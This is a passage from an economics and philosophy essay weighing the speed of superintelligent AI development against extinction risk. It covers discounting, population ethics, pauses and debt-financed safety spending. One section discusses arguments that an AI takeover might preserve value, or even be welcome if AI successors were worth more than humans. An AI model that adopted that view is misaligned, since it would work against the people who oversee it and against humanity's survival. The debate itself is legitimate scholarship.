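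Other critics object that people care about more than their own years of life, since they also want their children to live and humanity to continue. In the forum discussion, Bostrom replies that concern for children is a reason to wait, while concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry. In the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. That may be true within families, but it doesn't answer the point about humanity's survival, which he says he set aside for a later analysis. He also says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but he thinks it's useful to work out its implications because it may be part of a more plausible view.

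A little concern for humanity's survival justifies a much longer delay. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if launching today carries a 50% risk of extinction and safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16%, and still expect to live for nearly 700 years on average.

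Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AI deployment risk*, also finds that people who care about their own survival should take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. He warns that better safety techniques may not always lower existential risk, because selfish developers might respond by launching sooner. Barnett, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, doubts that the risk of extinction should exempt AI from ordinary policy analysis.

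Average life expectancy can also rise while most people lose. Suppose AI gives 1,400 years to a tenth of the population and nothing to the rest. The average after a safe launch would be 176 years, and the break-even extinction risk would be 77%. But nine in ten people would risk their lives for no benefit to themselves.

One reader of the paper pointed out that Bostrom's arithmetic assigns the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies as to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that 97% is the point at which life expectancy stops rising and that he never called it an acceptable risk. He added that killing 97% of people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery would leave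 people with very unequal lives. Both are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they are also reasons not to decide by average life expectancy, because it accounts for neither.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and ignores their preferences. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to a thousand. He also finds it shocking that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

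A patient can refuse surgery, but no one can opt out of the risk when a company launches a dangerous AI. Bostrom replies that his analysis can inform the choice regardless of who makes it. Häggström's demand for consent is reasonable for a decision this large, but a delay also burdens people who haven't agreed to it. A majority of healthy voters could make dying patients wait for years. Those patients should therefore get a hearing, and perhaps early access to safer medical tools, but their situation hardly justifies letting them put everyone else's lives at risk.

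Häggström also thinks that readers will take away a case for speed, and that Bostrom can avoid criticism by saying he only explored one moral view. The paper does state that it supports no particular policy, but its motto is advice about policy, and readers who remember the motto may forget the assumptions behind it.

### Pauses in practice

Bostrom models the launch date as if one person could set it. In practice, he writes, a pause might drive work underground, into less cooperative countries, or into military programmes that governments exempt. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, leading to a dangerous leap in AI once it ended. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people less willing to accept one later. Even failed calls for a pause could do some good, for example by increasing funding for safety research.

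The danger depends partly on who pauses. Bostrom most favours a pause by a leading company, which would use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, much less than the 1.3-year pause in the scenario above. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might continue after it was no longer needed. An international ban would leave fewer places for the work to continue, but enforcing it could require intrusive powers. He sees some promise in a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

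Even a pause of a few months could be worth a lot. In the same scenario, researchers remove 30% of the risk in the first 3.6 months after the system exists. If the risk starts at 20%, a pause of that length lowers it by 6 percentage points, and a reduction of only 0.22 points would make up for the deaths during the wait. If researchers removed just 5% of the risk per year, the pause would lower it by 0.3 points, which is slightly more than enough. If the risk started at 10%, that slower progress wouldn't be enough.

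The 2026 calls for slower development and training pauses that year involve the same trade-off, usually over much shorter periods than Bostrom's longest delays. The table shows how many people would die during pauses of various lengths, assuming that AI would otherwise have ended all deaths and that each pause delays this by its full length.

| Length of pause | Deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed |
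|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2.4 million | 0.03 points |
| Six months | 31 million | 0.37 points |
| One year | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| Five years | 310 million | 3.7 points |

For a company's training pause, these figures are closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Nobody waits longer for cures if the company makes up the lost time or a competitor delivers them on the original date. If a competitor does so, the pause may also improve safety less, because the competitor's system could be just as dangerous. We can tell little from a pause's length about what people lose unless we also know how much it delayed the medical benefits and what researchers did with the time.

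A permanent ban is harder to justify to people alive today, but it is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they propose a global ban of unlimited duration. Under Bostrom's simplest model, such a ban would be justified if the risk were 99% and safety work made no progress. They disagree with him largely about how big the danger is and whether research can reduce it.

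Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so waiting a few more decades will suit them. By the time they grow old, younger people with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them.

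## How much should people who do not yet exist count?

Bostrom's timing models count only people alive today. Many utilitarians would give future people equal weight, but "equal weight" combines two claims, and someone can accept either one without the other. The first is that a unit of welfare counts the same whenever someone enjoys it, which means setting pure time preference (ρ) to zero. The second is that adding happy people to the world makes it better.

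Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance that humanity dies out by 0.1 percentage points, but only for this year. Suppose also that consumption grows by 2% a year, the population stays constant, people alive now have 40 more years each, and the background extinction hazard (h) is 0.1% a year. With η = 2, the table shows the largest share of one year's consumption that each person should give up for the measure.

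| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would ever live counts | 87% | 38% |
| Only people alive now count | 20% | 17% |

The 87% is high because humanity can expect another 1,000 years, with nearly 7 units of welfare a year for each person alive at the time. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk saves about 7 of those 7,000 units, which is more than a year of life is worth at today's consumption. Time preference makes a large difference if everyone counts, but hardly any if only living people do, because they will die within decades.

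### Does welfare matter less because it comes later?

Ramsey blamed time preference on "the weakness of the imagination". If ρ is 1%, one death today counts as much as about 22,000 deaths in a thousand years, though the later victims lose just as much. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen argued that we should count a future benefit for less if it may never arrive, but not merely because it comes later.

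People are impatient in practice. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33% a year. At that rate, one death today would count as much as 17 deaths ten years from now. Nobody would run a health service using that rate, so behaviour in experiments seems a poor guide to what we owe other people.

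Even Ramsey may not have held his famous view consistently. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he says he sees time in perspective, as he sees space, and that the eventual death of everything has almost no present value for him.

### What a zero rate demands

The American economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a zero discount rate on future welfare would require too much sacrifice. He imagined an investment, open only to the present generation, that pays a small sum every year forever. Each dollar invested reduces the investors' welfare by a limited amount but helps endless later generations, so at a zero rate they ought to invest more, however much they have already invested. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

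A zero rate also causes a mathematical problem, which *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) traces to Ramsey and the economist Tjalling Koopmans, among others. If humanity lasts forever, total welfare is infinite whether each person has 6 units every year or 7, so the totals can't show that 7 is better. An extinction hazard of 0.1% a year solves this, because the expected totals are then 6,000 and 7,000.

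Ramsey avoided the problem by measuring how far people fall short of Bliss, the ceiling on utility. Under his rule, the amount saved multiplied by marginal utility should equal the gap between Bliss and current welfare. With η = 2, the gap is 1/c and marginal utility is 1/c², so people should save as much as they consume, which is half their income. With η = 3, they should save a third. That is still a lot, but a high η clearly limits how much people should save.

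It also limits Arrow's demand if later generations will be richer. The next table uses the first table's assumptions, with ρ = 0. It compares the value of a dollar invested today that pays 4 cents a year for as long as humanity lasts with the sacrifice that the 0.1-point cut in extinction risk would justify.

| η | Value today of 4 cents a year | Share of a year's consumption worth giving up to cut extinction risk by 0.1 points |
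|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.90 | nearly all |
| 2 | 98 cents | 87% |
| 3 | 66 cents | 73% |

At η = 1 the dollar is well spent, at η = 2 it roughly breaks even, and at η = 3 people should keep it. Without growth it would be worth $40 at any η, so Arrow's worry is most serious if descendants won't be richer. But even at η = 3, the average American should be willing to live on about $11,000 for a year to cut the extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point. With a high η, extra wealth is worth almost nothing to descendants, but each year of their lives still contains at least 6 units of welfare. Anyone who agrees with Shulman and Thornley that longtermism is too demanding for voters therefore can't make it less so by choosing a higher η.

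### Reasons to favour people closer in time

Raising ρ would help, but doing so needs a justification. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggests kinship, since the next generation are our children and later generations will be more and more distantly related to us. He concedes that this is a reason to discount for distance in the family tree, which only roughly matches distance in time.

Beard and Kaczmarek defend time preference with a story about a collapsed mine. A tunnel lets people pass from shaft A to shaft B, but not back. Miners trapped in B can get help from both shafts, while those trapped in A can get help only from A. If everyone in A treats all the trapped miners alike, those in B receive more care. Rescuers in A should therefore put their own shaft first, even though all the miners' lives are equally valuable. Present people are like the miners trapped in A because nobody born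 later can help them, whereas people in 2150 can get help from their contemporaries and from everyone before them.

This is a decent argument for leaving poverty in 2150 to the rich people alive then. It doesn't work for an extinction risk in the 2030s, because people born later can't prevent it. They are like the miners in shaft B when a fire is about to destroy it and only people in shaft A can put it out.

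Beard and Kaczmarek are too optimistic when they call the effect of time preference on the case for preventing extinction "relatively small and unimportant". In the first table, raising ρ from zero to 1% cuts the future welfare at stake by a factor of more than eleven. But the same 1% makes a small improvement in people's lives a thousand years from now count 22,000 times less. Someone with a positive ρ who still wants to help the future should therefore focus on preventing extinction.

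### Is it good to create happy people?

Partha Dasgupta describes a choice between saving a dying person, who would then live 50 more happy years, and letting her die and creating someone new who would have 50 equally happy years. The total welfare is the same either way, but many people think we have a stronger reason to save her. She would lose 50 years by dying, while nobody loses anything if the new person is never created.

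On the impersonal view, the two options are equally good if nothing else differs. On the person-affecting view, only the benefit to the woman who already exists counts. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the idea behind this view by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On intermediate views, a new happy life counts for something, but less than an existing one.

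Besides lowering the value of preventing extinction, the strict person-affecting view implies that present people have no reason to pay for their descendants' consumption, whether those descendants are rich or poor. This is because almost any large policy changes who meets whom and which children are born. In two centuries, the people living under a strict AI policy won't be the same individuals who would have lived under a lax one, so neither policy makes any of them better off than they would otherwise have been. The view therefore also implies that it is fine to leave a ruined world to whoever is born into it, which few people would accept.

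Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, tries to avoid this result by starting from rights instead of total welfare. He holds that people who will probably exist in the future already have rights against us as "expected persons", but weaker ones than people who exist now. He thinks we would wrong the people of two thousand years from now if we chose trivial luxuries over protecting them. On this view, the far future is not the most important consideration in everything we do, but it is still a major moral priority. The view doesn't include a number, so we can't use it to decide whether to give up 20% of a year's consumption or 87%.

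### Ten million years for one percentage point

The best-known impersonal argument for safety, in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), begins as an argument for speed. Bostrom assumes that the group of galaxies around our own contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people. A century's delay in settling them would therefore lose 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If advanced computers could run human minds, he estimates the loss at 10²⁹ lives per second.

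Yet he concludes that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste about 1% of a billion-year future, while extinction would waste all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The size of this number depends on the assumption that humanity faces no other risks while it waits. If there is a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, each year of delay lowers the chance of ever reaching the stars by about 0.1%, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth only about ten years of delay. Waiting ten million years would mean almost certain extinction. This is true even if advanced technology would eventually end the background risk, because people remain exposed to it until then. Ten years is still longer than most proposed pauses, so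 Bostrom's conclusion holds for measures that reduce risk by a full percentage point.

Bostrom also considers people who care only about those alive today. If no one alive today will live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, and preventing it is one important cause among several. But if there is even a 1% chance that some will live that long, people alive today have an enormous amount to gain, and they need the technology to arrive before they die. Anyone who cares only about them would then have to balance safety against speed, a problem Bostrom took up again in 2026.

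### Does the welfare of AI successors count?

Barnett argues that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation, and that utilitarians who want to delay AI usually overlook this difference. If the AIs were conscious, or had preferences that matter morally, their welfare would have to count like anyone else's, and much of the value that Bostrom fears losing might survive. Barnett doesn't deny that it would be terrible if everyone alive died, but he thinks the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species that an impartial utilitarian has no reason to share.

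A related post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, compares several moral perspectives and finds that only one, which is not total utilitarianism, clearly supports a long delay.

How much this matters depends on the value of an AI civilisation compared with a human one. Call the ratio a. If a takeover always leads to such a civilisation, preventing it saves only 1 − a of the future's value. On Bostrom's original assumptions, one percentage point of safety is then worth:

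| Expected value of a | Delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years |
| 0.5 | 5 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years |
| 1 | none |

So a utilitarian who values AI welfare can still favour a delay if she expects an AI civilisation to be even slightly worse than a human one. But if she expects it to be slightly better, she should welcome the takeover, because the same astronomical numbers then count in its favour. An argument based on the size of the future therefore depends heavily on whether one thinks a is above or below 1.

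Critics offer several reasons to think it falls below 1. We know that humans are conscious, but not whether AIs will be. AIs might also want things that seem worthless to us, whereas future humans will probably inherit many of our values. Barnett replies that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation could also turn out to be much better than ours. And if "worthless to us" just means different from what humans want, he thinks the second objection assumes the preference for humans that he is questioning.

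A reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* describes how human control might be good for total welfare even if most humans don't care about total welfare. Suppose that 10% of people, weighted by wealth, want to use vast amounts of computing power to create as much welfare as possible, and the other 90% care about status. The 10% could buy the computing power from people who have no use for it. This requires the altruists to be rich and the others to be willing to sell.

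The strongest reply, I​ would argue, is absent.

Waiting could let people learn whether a takeover would be good or bad. Suppose a is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so that its expected value is 1 and a takeover looks neither good nor bad. If people could learn the value of a before giving up control, they could keep control if it is 0 and hand it over if it is 2, for an expected value of 1.5. They can make this choice only before a takeover, which can't be undone. The gain is smaller if the research fails, or if people would refuse to hand over control however good their successors were.

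None of this affects someone who counts only people alive now. The AI successors don't exist yet either, so on her view their welfare can't make up for anyone's death.

### The more danger, the less future

The risk of extinction is the reason to try to prevent it, but that risk also shortens the expected future and so makes it less valuable to protect. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

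The philosopher David Thorstad uses this kind of reasoning to challenge longtermism. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk h each year, it can expect to survive 1/h more years. Avoiding one catastrophe today therefore saves 1,000 expected years if h is 0.1%, but only 100 if h is 1%, because another catastrophe would probably end humanity soon anyway. People who believe that the world is very dangerous should therefore put less value on removing any single danger, unless they expect the other dangers to fade.

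*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that extinction risks may well fade. Nuclear war can happen in any year, so the risk builds up for as long as the weapons exist. Superintelligent AI may be more like a single trial that humanity either survives or doesn't. A friendly superintelligence might even remove the other risks permanently, and the post gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A 5% chance of a million safe years adds 50,000 expected years, fifty times as many as under Stern's constant hazard. The post admits that the 5% is a guess, but Thorstad's conclusion holds only if the chance is very close to zero.

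Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If annual hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, and nearly all of that comes from the lower hazard.

Growiec and Prettner find a related problem. When people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they become less patient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. A selfish person discounts the future for both her own risk of death and the risk of extinction. Someone who cares equally about her descendants can largely ignore her own death, since her children will enjoy what she leaves behind, but she can't ignore extinction, which would kill them too.

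The paradox applies most clearly to slow projects. If safety research will take thirty years to produce results, there is a 97% chance that someone will be alive to use them when h is 0.1%, but only a 41% chance when h is 3%. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that people believe will lower the hazard itself, which is most of what AI safety is for. Halving a hazard of 10% a year adds ten expected years for everyone, which even very impatient people would value highly.

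Beard and Kaczmarek would discount only for risks that our choice doesn't change. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* also requires that our choice make no difference once the event has happened. An asteroid that would kill everyone in 2100 whether or not we had paid for AI safety meets both conditions.

### Inequality aversion and population size

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) uses a climate model to examine these questions. In the model, humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, which rises with each degree of warming above 1°C. The model sets ρ at zero and compares doing nothing with limiting warming to 3°C or 2°C.

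Even a tiny effect of warming on extinction risk can decide the result. With η = 2 and total utilitarianism, the 3°C limit beats doing nothing if each degree of warming adds one in ten million to the yearly risk of extinction, even when warming does no other damage. The model has to run for about 10,000 years to show this, because a shorter horizon leaves out many of the people the policy would save. But if each degree adds more than 50 percentage points to the yearly risk, doing nothing is better in the model, because there is so little hope for the future that people do better to enjoy the present.

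Population ethics matters when the effect on extinction risk is small. Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians divide that total by the number of people who ever live, so they count extra generations as an improvement only if the average rises. With η = 1.5, total utilitarians prefer the 2°C limit to the 3°C one when each degree adds one in ten million to the extinction hazard. Average utilitarians prefer it only if the effect is about a hundred times larger.

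The effect of η is harder to predict. *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) explains that a higher η reduces the welfare present people lose by paying, but also reduces the welfare gained from a lower risk of extinction. In the paper's model, the value of a life depends on how far consumption exceeds a fixed threshold, and a higher η makes consumption far above that threshold worth less. A low η usually, but not always, favours the strictest policy.

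A later paper, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2023), allows for disasters that sharply reduce both population and consumption. It finds that strict climate policy is best when η is either low or high. A low η gives a lot of weight to the ordinary losses of rich descendants, while a high η gives those losses little weight but gives the catastrophe much more. The case for paying is weakest for people with a middling η, who discount the losses of the rich but don't give the catastrophe enough weight to make up for it. The same should hold for an AI disaster that leaves its survivors poor.

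## Can richer future people be made to pay?

People in 2100 may be much richer than people today, but they could pay only indirectly for the safety work that protects them. The researchers, computers and inspectors that make AI safer in 2026 have to come from what the world produces in 2026, because nobody can send goods back from 2100. But people today could leave fewer roads, factories and houses to the future. If they pay for safety by investing less and consume as much as before, their descendants bear the cost.

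Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, explain the idea with two islands. Smog from Windward Island drifts over Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back in exchange for cleaner air. But the Windward Islanders also float gifts downwind to Leeward Island. If they cut the smog and keep some of the gifts to offset the expense, both islands can end up better off.

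Governments can do something similar by borrowing. When a government sells bonds to pay for safety research, some investors buy the bonds instead of financing a factory. Interest rates rise, and the least profitable investments don't go ahead, which economists call crowding out. Broome and Foley point out that this isn't literally borrowing from the future. When the debt falls due in 2056, taxpayers alive then repay bondholders alive then. The repayment only moves money within that generation, which is poorer as a whole because the factory was never built.

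Pensions are another way to charge richer future people, because generations overlap. Young people could pay the old larger pensions now and collect larger pensions from the next generation later. That might compensate old people for slower growth, but hardly for a cure that came too late to help them.

### When passing on the cost raises welfare

Suppose a government takes $100 from investment that would have earned 5% a year. Thirty years later, people are $432 poorer than they would have been. The table shows how much welfare they lose, measured in dollars to someone today, assuming ρ = 0 and humanity is sure to survive. If the government took the $100 from present consumption instead, the loss would be $100.

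| Consumption in thirty years | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's | $43 | $4 |
| 1.8 times today's (2% growth) | $239 | $132 |
| Same as today's | $432 | $432 |
| Half of today's | $864 | $1,729 |

Taking the money from investment is much better if people become ten times richer, but worse if growth is ordinary, even at η = 2.

The shift raises total welfare only if the return on investment is below the Ramsey rate, ρ + ηg. The return determines how much future people lose, and the Ramsey rate determines how much less each of their dollars counts. A tenfold rise in thirty years is about 8% growth a year, so the Ramsey rate is about 8% at η = 1 and 16% at η = 2, both well above the 5% return. With 2% growth, the corresponding rates are 2% and 4%, and η would have to exceed about 2.5 for the shift to help.

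The top row also assumes that investments earn only 5% while the economy grows by 8%. That could happen if the boom surprised everyone, but AI would probably raise the return on capital too. At 10%, the $100 would have become $1,745. At η = 1, losing that counts as $174, which is worse than cutting consumption today. At η = 2, it counts as $17, which is still better than cutting consumption today.

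People who share Stern's values should dislike shifting the cost of ordinary climate policy to future people. At his discount rate of 1.4%, the $432 counts as $285. Broome and Foley accept that the best outcome would require a sacrifice from the present generation. They propose borrowing because, after decades of climate negotiations, they are convinced that governments won't agree to that sacrifice.

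### The climate proposals

Broome and Foley's World Climate Bank would sell bonds lasting perhaps 300 years, backed by carbon taxes and a share of national tax revenues. The money would pay for clean energy and compensate people who lose from the change, including the owners of coal and oil reserves. They don't think polluters deserve compensation. They regard pollution as an injustice to its victims and want most of the gains to go to the poor and people who have emitted little.

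In *Climate Change and Intergenerational Well-being*, the economist Jeffrey Sachs (2014) also argues for paying through public debt, which might mean that present people don't need to sacrifice anything. He describes the usual debate as one about how much they should sacrifice.

Sachs later worked with Laurence Kotlikoff and others to calculate how large the transfers between generations would be. *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2019) combines a carbon tax with transfers that give every generation the same percentage gain. A tax that starts at $30 and rises by 1.5% a year makes everyone 0.73% better off, measured in consumption. This requires governments to subsidise early generations by up to 1.2% of their lifetime consumption and tax later ones by up to 8.1%. Without the transfers, present people lose up to 0.84% and future people gain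 up to 7.54%.

If climate damage is six times larger, the best tax starts at $70 and everyone gains almost 5%, but the taxes on some future generations reach 50.1% of lifetime consumption. Voters seem very unlikely to pay that much just because earlier generations agreed to it. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* uses a version of the model with separate regions, which keeps the burden on every generation in every region below 10% and still produces gains of at least 4%. In that model, the tax does far too little unless all the major emitters adopt it immediately.

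*Public debt and intergenerational ethics* (Rendall, 2021) defends using debt to pass costs to richer future generations, on the grounds that countries already ask rich citizens to pay a larger share of public costs. Rendall compares climate policy to a justified war, which governments often finance with debt because later generations benefit from the victory. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls such schemes "intergenerational extortion" because the present generation gets paid to stop doing harm. Rendall replies that no bargaining takes place, since people today decide how much to leave. The moral question is then how much they ought to leave, and Rendall argues that leaving slightly less to people who are already rich may be fair.

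That reply holds only if the heirs turn out to be rich. The duty Rendall describes is to prevent future people's impoverishment, so it doesn't justify passing costs on to heirs who turn out to be poor.

### Would present people really escape the cost?

Much investment benefits people who are alive now, so they lose too if bonds crowd out spending on schools or medical research. The philosophers Aaron Maltais and Rob Lawlor both raise this problem. Lawlor argues that the promise of a solution without sacrifice could harm both present and future people. In *Making our Children Pay for Mitigation*, Maltais thinks borrowing would be much better than doing nothing, but doubts that it would motivate present people as strongly as its supporters hope.

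Safety bonds might also crowd out the wrong investments. Higher interest rates stop the projects with the lowest expected returns. Companies that expect enormous profits from AI would keep building data centres, so the bonds would mostly displace things like housing.

A country can avoid most of the crowding out of investment at home by borrowing abroad. Rendall suggests that the United States, or a small group of rich countries, could use this method to finance clean-energy research on the scale of the Apollo programme (about $15 billion a year). The same method would work for AI safety. The borrowing country's future taxpayers would repay the foreign lenders, and much of the lost investment would occur in other countries.

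Some of those countries may be poor. The $100 might come out of investment in the country of the worker who consumes $10,000 a year. With 2% growth, people there will consume about $18,000 a year in thirty years. Their loss of $432 would count as roughly $950 at η = 1, compared with $100 for an American who gives up $100 of consumption today. Rendall would spend some of the borrowed money to help poor countries, which would reduce the unfairness.

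It is also unclear what it means to leave future people no worse off when a policy changes how many of them there are. Arrhenius notes that the same total resources, divided among far more people, might leave each of them with a bad life. Broome concedes in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* (2024) that common notions of efficiency fail in such cases, and that his replacement has less practical significance.

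In the extreme case, safety spending prevents extinction, and people who exist only because of it have little reason to complain that they inherited less capital. But a measure that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points prevents extinction only one time in a thousand. In the other cases, humanity would have survived anyway or dies out despite the measure, and any survivors have paid for insurance they turned out not to need. That doesn't make the insurance a bad purchase, since nobody could have known in advance whether it would be needed.

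### Borrowing in the shadow of AI

Future people lose the $432 only if they exist. If there is a 10% chance that humanity dies out first, the expected loss falls to $389, and the case for taking the money from investment gets slightly stronger.

A disaster with survivors has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people become ten times richer and a 10% chance that they end up half as rich as today. The expected loss then counts as $125 at η = 1 and $177 at η = 2, so cutting consumption now would be better in both cases, and by more at the higher η. This assumes that the missing investments would have survived the disaster, since a factory that would have been destroyed anyway is no loss. Bonds that pay less in bad times wouldn't solve the problem, because they would help future taxpayers at the expense of future bondholders without replacing the missing investments.

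AI could also change the cost of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, observe that people have little reason to save if they expect to be rich soon, or if they expect to be dead. Either belief should therefore raise interest rates. If the extinction hazard is written separately, the Ramsey formula gives

r = ρ + h + ηg

With ρ at 1%, η at 1 and no extinction hazard, the interest rate is 2% when growth is 1% and 31% when growth is 30%.

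The same interest rate can reflect different beliefs about the future. A rate of 7% could come from 6% growth with no hazard, or from 1% growth with a hazard of 5% a year. Either way, a debt of $100 grows to $761 in thirty years. In the first case, people are by then 5.7 times richer, so the debt burdens them about as much as $133 would today. In the second, there is a 79% chance that nobody is left to repay it, and any survivors are only 1.35 times richer, so it burdens them as much as $565 would today. Borrowing is therefore a good way to charge future people if the rate is high because of expected growth, but a poor way if it is high because they may not survive.

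Chow and colleagues list some reasons why faster growth might not raise interest rates. Uncertainty about growth can lower rates, because people save in case things go badly. Rates may also fail to rise if new products keep extra money useful to the rich, or if people care mainly about keeping up with their neighbours.

So far, news about AI seems to have lowered the US government's borrowing costs. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

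In the simplest model, with η = 2, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. (An extreme outcome could be extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering.) Neither seems a natural response to faster AI progress, though investors may have found the new models reassuring. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests instead that people who hold government debt are in effect betting on productivity growth. If AI makes the economy more productive, the government's finances improve and its bonds become safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

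Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, and shares return over 20 percentage points more than safe bonds. Such a gap can arise when the gains go mainly to shareholders, while other people expect to consume less and want safe savings.

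The interest rate would be a poor guide to the burden of government borrowing in that world, even though it would make borrowing look almost free. If the bonds displaced investments earning 20%, each $100 borrowed would leave people $23,700 poorer after thirty years. Those people would be about 23 times richer on average than people today, so their loss would be equivalent to a loss of over $1,000 for people today at η = 1, and $45 at η = 2. These figures are too high because some of the 20% is a reward for risk, but at η = 1 the loss would exceed $100 even if the estimate were ten times too high.

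### Waiting until people are richer

Another way to make richer people pay is to leave safety to them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a model in which safety is a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer. Technology makes it possible to consume an amount A, which grows at 2% a year. People consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety. The yearly extinction hazard is

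h = k · A^α · x^β

where k sets the overall level of danger, α measures how quickly technology adds to the hazard, and β how quickly giving up consumption reduces it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If A doubles and people spend nothing on safety, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their consumption at the old level and spend all the extra output on safety, x is a half and the hazard falls to half of what it was (2 × ¼).

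A planner gives up consumption until the last 1% cut costs as much welfare as it saves:

c · u′(c) = β · h · (value of the future)

Poor people value extra consumption so much that they spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, giving up a given share of their consumption loses them less utility, provided that η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is above 1. Once they start spending on safety, they do so until the utility lost from spending a little more equals the benefit, which grows with both the hazard and the value of the future. Since the utility lost keeps shrinking while the value of the future levels off, the hazard has to fall to keep the two equal.

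With η at 1.5 and ρ at 2%, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another 25 years and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. Later generations pay heavily for this, because an ever larger share of what they could consume goes to safety. In the long run, their potential consumption grows by 2% a year, but their actual consumption grows by only 0.8%.

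The model depends on η being above 1. If η is 1, the hazard falls, but so slowly that extinction is eventually certain. If η is below 1, the hazard never falls to zero, because extra consumption stays too attractive.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually makes long-term survival more likely, because people spend less time in the dangerous period. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth would eventually be fatal, because the hazard would never fall to zero.

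This is a much better argument for general economic growth than for rushing AI. It depends on everything that affects the risk speeding up together. If dangerous technology advances faster while the tools for controlling it improve at their old pace, survival can become impossible. Some risks also come from inventing a technology rather than living with it. If building superintelligence carries a 10% risk whenever it happens, building it ten years sooner only brings that risk forward. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a scenario in which AI has already taken over and does nothing to reduce risks that rise with consumption. In that scenario, faster growth shortens humanity's expected lifespan.

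Waiting also fails if the danger comes before the wealth. Jones describes a "time of perils" when people are advanced enough to face high risks but not rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. At 2% growth, incomes take 35 years to double, so if dangerous AI arrives in the 2030s, the people who have to deal with it will be about as rich as people today. AI could make them much richer much sooner, but only if they survive it.

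Carl Shulman explains on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium that asteroids are safer to leave to richer future people than man-made risks are. The cost of deflecting an asteroid grows more slowly than the economy, so protection becomes easier to afford. But limiting a dangerous technology costs more as the industry built on it becomes more valuable. A rule that costs AI companies 5% of their output will cost ten times as much once their output is ten times larger, and more people will have a reason to fight it.

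### Charging those who expect the gains

Some of the people who expect to get rich from AI are already alive, and many are already rich. Taking $100 of consumption from someone ten times richer than the average American reduces welfare only as much as taking $10 from the average American at η = 1, or $1 at η = 2. That loss is less than a quarter of what it would be if equally rich people paid in thirty years, because nobody loses three decades of investment returns. But if the rich person pays by investing less, most of the cost still falls on future people.

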